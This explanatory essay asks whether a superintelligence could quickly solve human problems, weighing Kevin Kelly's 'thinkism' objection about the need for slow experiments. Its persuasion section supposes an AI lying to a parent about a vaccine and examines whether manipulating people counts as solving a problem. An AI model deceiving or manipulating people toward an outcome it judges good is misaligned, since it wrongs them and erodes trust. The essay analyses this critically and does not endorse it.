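# Could a superintelligence solve most human problems, and how far would the need for experiments slow it down?

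## The argument from problem-solving and Kelly's objection

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and planning. Many people who expect such a system also expect it to end poverty, most diseases and other long-standing problems soon after it arrives. They reason that intelligence is the ability to solve problems, so a machine with vastly more intelligence would solve vastly more problems. Critics answer that much of what humanity does not know can be learned only through experiments, and that an experiment on a cell, a reactor or a patient takes time however clever the experimenter is. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the term "thinkism" for the belief, which he rejects, that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back.

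The heads of the largest AI companies now express this hope themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a December 6, 2026 podcast that AI was on the verge of discoveries people had thought impossible. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) lists nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold among his predictions. Altman said he found it hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly any of this would come. A month earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told prospective investors that in less than ten years AI could stop four diseases from being major unsolved challenges for medicine. *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that an essay he wrote in 2024 made that timetable conditional on powerful AI arriving first, and set different goals for cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness. TechSpot's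 headline, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), is much stronger than his forecast.

### Intelligence as the achievement of goals

Psychologists have often defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems. In 1937, W. V. Bingham defined it as an organism's ability "to solve new problems", and *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes "the ability to solve hard problems". The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found that nearly all such definitions describe an individual that deals with something outside itself, has goals there that it can reach or miss, and has to learn because it does not fully know its surroundings in advance. Drawing on these shared features, they defined an agent's intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On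 the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses this definition at length. An agent here is anything that acts and perceives. In the mathematical version, it sends actions to its environment and gets perceptions and rewards back. Its intelligence is the reward it can expect, summed over every environment that a computer could generate, with simpler environments counting for more.

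On this definition, it is close to a tautology that a superintelligence would solve more problems than people do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that a superhuman machine should achieve more goals than humans, in a wider range of environments. But Legg and Hutter's agent learns by acting and observing the results, not by thought alone.

The definition also doesn't imply that an intelligent agent will solve a problem within any particular number of months or years. Legg and Hutter observe that somebody with unlimited time could solve a hard problem with very little intelligence, by trying a huge number of possible solutions. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt "as quickly as possible given the constraints imposed by the problem at hand". If a trial has to follow patients for five years, that is one of the constraints, and even the most intelligent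 agent conceivable would have to wait. How tight the constraints are for cancer depends on facts about cancer, which can't be derived from a definition of intelligence.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far superior to the most capable people in nearly every field, from creative work in science to dealing with others and judging wisely. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it is good at only one thing. The scientific community doesn't qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect and does many things worse than a single person. A system that met this definition would be a far better scientist than any human, but it could still have to wait for its cell cultures to grow.

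### From the last invention to the end of problems

The argument that intelligent machines would solve our problems goes back at least to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop far faster than it ever had. People could give the machines all the most difficult scientific problems, and medicine would make "giant strides every month". His guess for the date was 1978. In a note at the end of the chapter, the editor suggested that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time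 to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the doubt does not depend on it.

Three years later, Good (1965) gave the idea the form that people still quote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* began by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of such a machine, by which Good meant one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people usually leave out the end of that sentence, where Good added the proviso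 that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good also hoped that such machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men", as well as the social problems the machines themselves would create. Barrat reports that by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction".

Taken literally, the remark about the last invention means that people can stop inventing once a machine does it better. It does not follow that the machine would invent quickly, or that every human problem could be solved by an invention. Barrat skips over this gap in his paraphrase of Good, going directly from machines that out-invent people to machines that meet all their needs.

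Bostrom makes a similar argument with more hedging. He too writes that superintelligence may be the last invention humans need to make, and he expects it to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee. He finds it hard to think of a problem that it could not solve "or at least help us solve", and names disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. The claim that a superintelligence could help is much weaker than the claim that it could solve these problems, and hardly anyone on either side of the dispute denies it. He makes the stronger claim, that it could eliminate these evils, about a superintelligence "equipped with advanced nanotechnology", which the machine would first have to develop. He also writes that the passage from a roughly human-level machine to superintelligence "with revolutionary applications" might take days rather than years.

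### The five premises

Neither Good nor Bostrom sets the argument out step by step. It needs at least five premises:

1. Most serious human problems persist because nobody has worked out a solution.
2. A superintelligence could work solutions out.
3. It would need little new evidence to do so.
4. It could run the experiments it did need quickly, or replace them with computation.
5. People, or machines acting for them, would carry the solutions out.

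If all five are true, a superintelligence would soon rid humanity of most of its serious problems. In the third premise, "new evidence" means any observation or experimental result that people had not recorded before the superintelligence started work. An experiment is an intervention in the world or in a running program, made to see what happens.

The word "soon" in the conclusion rests mainly on premises 3 and 4, and each can partly make up for weakness in the other. Experiments would not delay a superintelligence if existing evidence already held every answer, or if experiments took no time, however many it needed. They would delay it when a problem calls for a lot of new evidence and that evidence comes in slowly. The conclusion that a superintelligence would solve these problems *eventually* does not require either premise at anything like full strength, but Good's giant strides every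 month do.

Premises 1 and 5 concern the world outside the laboratory. A problem that persists even though everybody knows the remedy is not evidence that intelligence is lacking, and a remedy that nobody pays for or accepts does not end the problem.

### Kelly's objection

Kelly coined the word "thinkism" in 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He returned to the objection in the fifth part of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay that *Wired* published in April 2017 as *The AI Cargo Cult*. The 2008 post criticises the idea of the Singularity, the supposed point at which self-improving machines make progress so fast that nobody can picture what lies beyond it. Kelly imagines that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on February 12, 2045, the ninety-seventh birthday of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hopes to live long enough to see it. Kelly's prediction for the next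 day is "Not much." The enthusiasts expected much more, including working nanotechnology within days, and Kelly argues that they confused intelligence with work. He found an example of this mistake in an essay by one of them, who supposed that even humans could probably overcome certain difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it".

Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that thinking alone will not reveal how a cell ages or how telomeres (the caps on the ends of chromosomes) fall off, and that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading the whole scientific literature and contemplating it. The necessary data do not exist yet, and getting them requires experiments on living things. These take "calendar time", which means years, months, or at the very least days, because nobody can speed up the slow metabolism of a cell. His other examples come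 from physics. He says no AI could think over all past experiments on nuclear fission and come up with working fusion in a day. (Kelly does write "fission", but a machine would first study past fusion experiments, so his example makes the case easier than it should be.) He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

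Kelly denies premises 3 and 4. He thinks that the existing evidence falls far short of what a solution to ageing or fusion requires, and that the missing experiments can go no faster than the processes they study. He also thinks computation cannot replace those experiments, since a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. He mostly leaves premise 1 alone. His examples are all things that nobody yet knows how to do, which fits that premise, although he would say that what is missing is data, while an enthusiast would say it is intelligence. He gives no example of a known remedy that fails for lack of money or political will, so he says little about premise 5 beyond remarking that a mind which builds no prototypes has "thoughts but not results".

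Kelly's view of premise 2 changed. In 2008 he saw nothing in the universe or in human minds to prevent a machine as smart as us, and thought a smarter one probable. By 2017 he was calling superhuman AI a myth, partly on the ground that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. On this view, intelligence is a bundle of many abilities with no common scale. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but it is less capable than us in other ways. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a related case against ranking minds on a single scale, and warns that an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assumptions about performance on others. But Kelly's conclusion does not follow from intelligence having many dimensions. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's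 Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why with an example from baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, yet every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than the post's author because they are better at every one of those skills. A machine likewise "only needs to outperform us". One commenter objected that the components of center fielding are well known and those of intelligence are not. That is fair, but it makes the comparison between machines and humans hard to measure, not meaningless. The argument from problem-solving requires only that a system be far better than people at the various tasks that make up research.

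### Not by thought alone, not instantly, not much faster

Kelly concedes more than his titles suggest. He has no doubt that a very capable AI can speed up science, if only because it would ask questions that no human would ask. In 2008 he wrote that the rate of discovery would "hopefully" rise significantly, and in 2017 that it "certainly" would. He ends the later essay by admitting that he could be wrong and that some kind of singularity is possible, though he thinks it highly unlikely. The other side has conceded a little too. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's researchers count the speed of real-world experiments among six constraints on the way to superintelligence. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes their caution that even AI far beyond the human level need not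 be omnipotent or certain to "cure" ageing. The newsletter's writer took this as a hint that the researchers think such feats quite possible.

With concessions like these on the table it is easy to lose track of what is still in dispute. People who argue about thinkism tend to run together three separate claims about a problem such as ageing:

- *Not by thought alone*: nobody can solve it without new evidence from the world.
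- *Not instantly*: nobody can solve it within hours or days of a superintelligence appearing.
- *Not much faster*: even with a superintelligence, solving it would take about as long as it would have taken anyway.

If solving a problem requires an experiment that takes a month, a superintelligence can't solve it by thought alone, and so can't solve it instantly. But it could still solve it much faster than people would. Suppose human scientists would need fifty years to cure a disease, with most of that time going to wrong hypotheses, badly chosen experiments and long gaps between studies. Suppose also that the cure requires only ten experiments of six months each, and that each depends on the result of the one before. A superintelligence that made no mistakes and left no gaps would finish in five years, ten times as fast as people. If the cure instead required eighty such experiments in a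 row, the superintelligence would need forty years and save only ten.

Kelly's examples support these claims to different degrees. The collider is good support for "not by thought alone", at least for facts that no existing data reveal. Much of the delay there comes from building the apparatus, though, and better engineers might build it faster. The fusion example is about getting working fusion "in a day", so it supports "not instantly" but is compatible with getting it in two years. Cell metabolism supports "not instantly" more firmly, because nobody can speed up a cell, and this sets a minimum length for an experiment. The length of the whole search also depends on how many experiments there are and how many can run at the same time.

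Kelly offers very little support for "not much faster", and his own concession about significant acceleration counts against it unless "significantly" means something modest. Yet his conclusion depends on something close to that claim. "Because thinkism doesn't work, you can relax," he wrote in 2008, and he predicted a Singularity that would always be near and never arrive. If fifty years of medical research were about to fit into five, the failure of thinkism would give readers no reason to relax. Kelly comes closest to supporting the claim when he remarks that immortality will take "many generations of experiments on living organisms". This is the right kind of reason, since generations of experiments have to follow one another, but he does not estimate how many there would be or how long each would last.

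## Which human problems persist for lack of knowledge

Nobody yet knows how to solve Kelly's main examples, ageing and fusion. But many serious problems persist even though people know how to solve them. Doctors know how to treat pneumonia in children and builders know how to build flats, yet children die of pneumonia and London is short of homes. Such cases count against premise 1, that most serious problems persist for want of a solution, and they make the argument depend more on premise 5, that somebody would carry out the solutions.

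One way to test both premises is to ask what is missing in each case. A problem persists for lack of something if supplying that thing for free, and changing nothing else, would solve it.

| What is missing | What would end the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | Somebody thinks of an explanation, design or proof that needs no new evidence | An open conjecture in mathematics |
| Data | Somebody makes an observation or runs an experiment for the first time | Whether a certain drug slows ageing in people |
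| Resources or construction | Somebody pays for and builds what engineers already know how to build | A town without clean water |
| Adoption or permission | People use a known remedy, or let others use it | A safe vaccine that parents refuse |
| Agreement | The parties settle what would count as a solution | Two states that claim the same land |

Premise 1 is true of problems that persist because people lack an idea or data, although thinking alone can supply the idea but not the data. It is false where a remedy is known but money, builders or permission are lacking. Where people want incompatible things, there may be no solution until somebody gives way. Most problems involve several of these obstacles at once, and a better idea can sometimes make up for a shortage of money or goodwill.

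### A disease without a cure and deaths with known remedies

Alzheimer's disease is one of the strongest medical examples supporting premise 1. Nobody can stop or reverse it, even with an unlimited budget. Antibody drugs that clear the protein amyloid from the brain slow the decline of people in the early stages, by about a quarter over eighteen months in the best-known trial. Researchers still argue about how far amyloid causes the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 57 million people were living with dementia in 2021, most of them with Alzheimer's, and that Alzheimer's and other dementias killed about 1.8 million people that year.

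Even so, some of this harm could be prevented with existing knowledge. A commission set up by *The Lancet* estimated in 2024 that addressing fourteen known risks, including hearing loss, high blood pressure and smoking, could prevent or delay nearly half of all dementia cases. This is an upper limit because it assumes that each risk causes dementia and that everyone could eliminate it.

By contrast, proven, low-cost interventions and access to good health care could have prevented most deaths of children under five in 2024. An estimated 4.9 million died that year, 2.3 million of them newborns, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). Deaths under five have fallen by more than half since 2000, but the decline has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. The burden is heaviest in sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia, according to UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child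 mortality* (2026). On current trends, 60 countries risk missing the target that governments set for 2030. Those countries are home to 42% of the world's young children, according to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026).

Good health care is expensive to provide. A newborn who isn't breathing needs a trained midwife within minutes, so somebody has to have trained her, paid her and built a clinic close enough to reach. Where such care is missing, it is mostly for lack of resources. Some parents also distrust vaccines or hospitals, so their children may go without care that is available.

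### Regulation and trials in medicine

Ruxandra Teslo (2026) questions premise 1 even for diseases that nobody can yet cure. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to speed up clinical trials, argues that regulation, trials and politics often limit medicine more than a shortage of intelligence does. She expects AI to make this worse, because a lot of money is going into faster laboratory research while the later stages remain slow.

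Teslo uses scientific progress as a rough stand-in for intelligence and asks whether more of it has been enough to unblock medicine. The number of new drugs approved per dollar of research has fallen for decades, while biologists' tools have become vastly more powerful. (Researchers call this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the improvement of computer chips.) Adaptimmune brought two therapies for rare cancers to market but is struggling to survive because they cost so much to develop. The scientists who made a gene-editing therapy for a single infant, "baby KJ", have all the scientific knowledge they need to help the next child, but manufacturing costs too much for them to do it easily, partly because of what regulators require.

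Baby KJ is the clearest of these cases, since the knowledge exists and other children go without. Eroom's law is weaker evidence. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reports that about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and when a drug fails because it doesn't work, it is because nobody knew enough to pick a better one. Teslo also says the decline has eased in the last decade. She credits this partly to better prediction of which drugs will work, for instance from genetics, which supports the enthusiasts. Another part comes from a shift towards cancers and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence, and that supports Teslo's own argument.

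Her best evidence is osteoporosis, a disease for which researchers can already predict well whether a drug will work. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their response to a drug reliably predicts how women will respond. About 84% of the large final trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet this predictability has not attracted much investment, and only two candidates remain in late development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to wait for enough fractures to happen among 10,000 or more participants, at a cost of between $500 million and $1 billion.

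Regulation accounts for some of that cost. Researchers needed twelve years to qualify bone density as a stand-in for fractures in trials, and Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque procedure. But somebody still has to find out whether the drug prevents fractures, and dropping the requirement would not answer that question. Teslo herself says that trials also teach researchers how a disease works, and that nothing can replace data from human beings. So a good part of her objection to relying on intelligence is about missing data. That part is consistent with premise 1 and instead challenges the premises about evidence and experiments, as Kelly's objection does.

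Her comparison with housing has no such complication. People have known how to build houses for centuries, and Teslo blames London's shortage on planning, environmental rules and NIMBYism, residents' opposition to building near their homes. She asserts this without much argument, and the prices of land, labour and credit matter too, but nobody thinks London needs a new invention to build more homes. Builders lack permission and, to some extent, public agreement. The shortage keeps some young couples out of the city but raises the value of landlords' flats, so landlords may not want it solved.

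### How fast people adopt what works

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in general in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that an AI system brings benefits when people deploy it, and that a long chain of events separates its invention from its deployment. In his slides for the essay, Narayanan splits the chain into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation. Adaptation includes changes to organisations and laws, which often require many people to act together. Better technology doesn't remove these obstacles. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everybody can see the harm the delay does.

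Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they admit that their whole thesis would then be more likely to be wrong. Their evidence is about much weaker systems. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about fifty uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that institutions mostly rely on decades-old statistical techniques.

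*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the best-known reply, written by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. It argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to buy software that predicts sepsis, but doctors started using ChatGPT without asking their hospitals. In one survey, 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Among legal professionals, the use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, by the American Medical Association, in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures are too far apart to be measuring the same habit, and neither shows whether patients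 got better.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei observes that individuals eventually adopt most health and consumer technologies, while the technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. A doctor can type a case into a chatbot without anyone's consent, but a company needs many approvals to sell a new drug, build a new type of reactor or put up ten thousand flats. The fast spread of chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how fast a superintelligence's inventions would spread.

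### When people want different things

Conflicting claims to territory do not by themselves explain why states go to war, as the political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995. No discovery about a valley can give all of it to both states that claim it, but war destroys things that both value, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose the valley is worth 100 to each state, the stronger state has a 0.6 probability of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting itself. The stronger state can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the weaker one 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the stronger state more than 50 and less than 70 is better than war for both.

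Fearon's main explanations for why they fight anyway are that each state has reasons to bluff about its strength, and that neither can trust the other to keep the bargain if the balance of power shifts. A brilliant mediator could reduce the bluffing if both sides believed it. The mistrust is harder to resolve, because a neighbour that grows stronger really might break its word. If both peoples hold the valley sacred and refuse to divide it, there may be no bargain to find.

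In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, named a wider class of such disputes "wicked problems". Their paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argues that these problems lack the clear statement and test for success found in "tame" problems, such as equations and chess puzzles. For example, someone who thinks poverty consists of low incomes will want to hand out money, while someone who thinks it comes from a lack of skills will want to build schools, so they can't agree on what the problem is without partly agreeing on what to do about it. Solutions can be better or worse but never simply correct, and there is no point at which the planner has finished. Planners also can't experiment freely, because a city that builds a motorway to see how it works can't easily undo it.

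On this account, someone would have to choose which definition of poverty a superintelligence should use, because it couldn't discover the right one. The label is easy to overuse, though. People who would never agree on a definition of poverty mostly agree that children shouldn't go hungry, and a government can feed them without settling the rest. Many political disputes are also partly about facts. A trustworthy forecast would narrow a dispute between two parties that both want lower rents but disagree about whether rent control would bring them. It wouldn't help settle one between people who want lower rents and people whose income depends on high ones.

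### Cheaper remedies and better institutions

Optimists have a good reply to much of this, which is that a superintelligence need not take present remedies, institutions and prices as given. Amodei's example is malaria, which is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it. A vaccine that people needed only once would make the logistics far simpler. A better remedy can therefore be useful even where one already exists, because it can make up for a shortage of clinics and nurses. Mobile phones spread across sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets, without help from charity, and Amodei hopes that other cheap technologies will do the same. On climate change, he expects better technology to lower the cost of action and so remove many of the objections to it.

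Another of his examples is less convincing. He suggests wiping out the mosquitoes that carry malaria with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population by themselves. This would take one or a few central actions instead of millions of treatments, but it would also take a political decision that binds everybody in the region, including those who object. By his own account, technologies stall at such decisions.

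Amodei runs a company that sells AI and is very optimistic about medicine, so his doubts about other fields deserve attention. He is less confident that AI can address inequality and economic growth than that it can invent technologies. His reasons are that economies are complicated and constrained by people, corruption and poverty worsen each other, and people may distrust treatments that work. He is most hopeful about health, and guesses that perhaps half of AI's medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He imagines "AI finance ministers" matching or beating the 10% annual growth that several East Asian economies once sustained, and wonders how to get governments to accept them.

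His dream scenario is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would raise income in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a head to China's present level in five to ten years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income is around $13,000 a head, so the region would come close to China's level only after ten years, and population growth would delay that further.

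Amodei is even more pessimistic about peace and governance. He sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health, because conflict is adversarial and AI can help both sides. It may also give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He suggests that AI could help citizens find common ground, make courts more impartial and get people the public services they are entitled to, but he calls these ideas vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian". Better institutions also have to be adopted, often by the same officials who benefit from the existing ones.

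### Persuasion

When Teslo raised the housing example at a dinner, an employee of an AI lab replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive", so political will would stop being scarce. The AI Futures Project likewise expects AI labs to use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not become hyperpersuasive, at least at getting people to act against their own interests, because they thought trained humans were already near the limit of what anyone could achieve.

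That limit now looks doubtful. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with world-championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament, in experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations. It reports that the AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the humans chose their issues, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Its advantage came from supplying more information faster, and coached experts could tie with it when it was held to human speed and message lengths. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition.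 Signing a petition or giving to charity isn't clearly against anybody's interests, so the narrow form of the prediction still stands.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the persuasive power AI has shown in the laboratory has carried over to the real world, although every political campaign can buy it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, for the research group Forethought, thinks it probably has not, and warns that persuasion is much harder to measure than skill at mathematics or hacking. One difference is that people in an experiment have agreed to sit through the conversation. Another is that in the real world opponents can use AI too. For example, a developer could use a chatbot to persuade residents to accept a tower block, while the residents' association uses one to persuade the council to reject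 it.

Would a problem count as solved if a superintelligence had manipulated people into accepting the solution? Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. Persuasion raises no difficulty. If parents refuse a vaccine because of a false rumour and an AI convinces them by showing that the rumour is false, the problem is solved.

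Whether manipulating people solves a problem depends on whether their refusal was merely in the way of a solution or was part of the problem. If an AI lies to a father about a measles vaccine and his daughter is vaccinated as a result, the AI has wronged him, and he may refuse the next vaccine when he finds out, but she is protected from measles. In the tower block case, however, the residents objected because they would lose something they valued, and they still lose it after the lie. A state that gives up its claim to the valley because of a forged history has been cheated, and the dispute may well start again when somebody exposes the forgery. A reasonable test is whether people would still accept the solution if they learned how the AI had won them over.

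Current methods of making AI more persuasive also make it more likely to fail that test. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. Extra training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A developer who rewarded a system only for getting people to agree would have reason to expect a similar loss of accuracy. Amodei rules out coercing people who refuse beneficial technology, and hopes that AI can improve their understanding of science instead. He is right to rule out coercion, but this means some people will keep refusing.

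### Counting the problems

Whether premise 1 holds for "most" human problems depends on how one counts them. Counting them by number doesn't settle the question, because nobody has a principled way to say where one problem stops and the next begins. There are several thousand rare diseases, most without an approved treatment, so a list of diseases makes lack of knowledge look like the main reason human problems persist. It would look like a minor reason on a list with a separate entry for every disputed border, city short of homes and corrupt ministry.

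Deaths are easier to count, and the figures support those who expect much from a superintelligence. Roughly 60 million people die each year, most of them old, and most from heart disease, cancer, strokes and other conditions that medicine can often postpone but seldom cure. Many die sooner than they need to because they lacked blood-pressure pills or smoked. But no amount of money or goodwill would let them live much beyond the present human lifespan unless someone learned how to slow ageing.

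Child deaths carry much more weight when measured in years of life lost. If a child who dies before the age of five loses 70 years and a person who dies of dementia loses ten, the 1.8 million dementia deaths in 2021 account for 18 million lost years. Even if only half of the 4.9 million child deaths in 2024 were preventable, that half would account for about 170 million, more than nine times as many. Including the years people spend living with dementia would narrow the gap.

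The third way is to ask people what troubles them. In the polling company Ipsos's survey *What Worries the World*, the leading answers are usually crime, inflation, poverty and inequality, unemployment and corruption. Experts don't fully understand any of these, and a superintelligence might find better policies for all of them. But in each case some people gain from the way things are or would have to pay for the change, so premise 1 is at its weakest here and the argument depends almost entirely on premise 5.

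## What can be worked out from evidence already collected

Scientists have not drawn every conclusion that the published record supports, and a superintelligence might draw many more. This gives some support to premise 3, which Kelly rejects, that a superintelligence would need little new evidence. Premise 3 is strongest in mathematics, because a proof needs no observations of the world.

### The mathematics of 2026

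The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero and, through them, the distribution of the prime numbers. Computers had checked more than ten trillion of these points without finding an exception, but infinitely many remained unchecked. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

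The proof could be checked without anyone reading its 17 million lines, which nobody could do in a day. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it on November 21 in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They had confirmed that the library's version of the hypothesis is the one number theorists mean, that Alpöge's code compiles, that it proves exactly that version, and that several independently written checking programs accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these programs checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

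OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on a single day that October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that it had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. OpenAI lists 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, but only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

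Kelly never denied that mathematicians can work by thought alone. But the results undermine the common inference that if able people have failed at a problem for generations, they must have lacked something other than intelligence. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years only because they hadn't found the right argument.

None of this has yet helped to feed or cure anyone. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could put some of them to use.

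### Why biology is different

Success in mathematics does not carry over directly to biology, partly because ideas in biology are harder to check. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, note that a computer can verify a candidate proof or algorithm at negligible cost, often as soon as a system has generated it. The system can therefore produce huge numbers of candidates and keep the few that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and the result is only partly informative. When a drug fails in mice, the problem may be the drug, the dose or the kind of mouse.

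The other difference is that the axioms of mathematics are enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can deduce from axioms what a particular gene does in the human liver. Evolution could have produced a different liver, so somebody has to look. Calculating the answer from physics would require knowing what the cell contains, and biologists have measured only part of that. Where they have made enough measurements of the right kind, as with the shapes of proteins, AI can predict a great deal from them.

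### Connections that nobody had made

Biologists have also overlooked things in their own records. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a possible treatment for Raynaud's disease by reading two sets of papers that hardly ever cited each other. One set was about Raynaud's, in which cold or stress makes the small blood vessels of the fingers clamp shut. These papers reported that patients often have unusually thick blood and that their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, clump together too easily. The other set was about fish oil, which thins the blood, makes platelets less sticky and relaxes blood vessels. Swanson made no new observations of his own, but used these findings to suggest in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

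Three years later DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave fish oil or olive oil to 32 patients for twelve weeks. Fish oil helped patients withstand cold for longer if they had Raynaud's disease by itself, but not if another disease had caused it. The trial was small, but it showed who benefits, which Swanson could not have learned from his reading. His case is also famous partly because his guess turned out well. Linking papers in this way can produce thousands of plausible treatments, most of which presumably don't work.

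Amodei gives CRISPR as an example of a late discovery. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise that they could repurpose it for general gene editing. He takes such delays as a sign that more talented researchers could make many discoveries sooner.

But biologists spent some of those years collecting evidence that the discovery needed. In 1987 a Japanese team described the odd repeats in bacterial DNA without knowing what they were for. In the early 2000s Francisco Mojica made a discovery from existing evidence when he compared the stretches between the repeats with sequence databases and found that some matched viruses. Showing that these stretches make a bacterium immune to matching viruses required an experiment on yogurt bacteria, published in 2007. Further experiments, up to 2012, were needed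 to identify the parts that cut DNA and show that researchers could aim them. A superintelligence reading the literature in 1990 would have learned about the repeats and little else. In 2008 it would have had many of the clues and might have saved a few years, but far fewer than 25.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's post on thinkism, argues that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first well-documented one flew in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses some 2,700 years ago, and lenses had become widespread by 1280, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until 1665.

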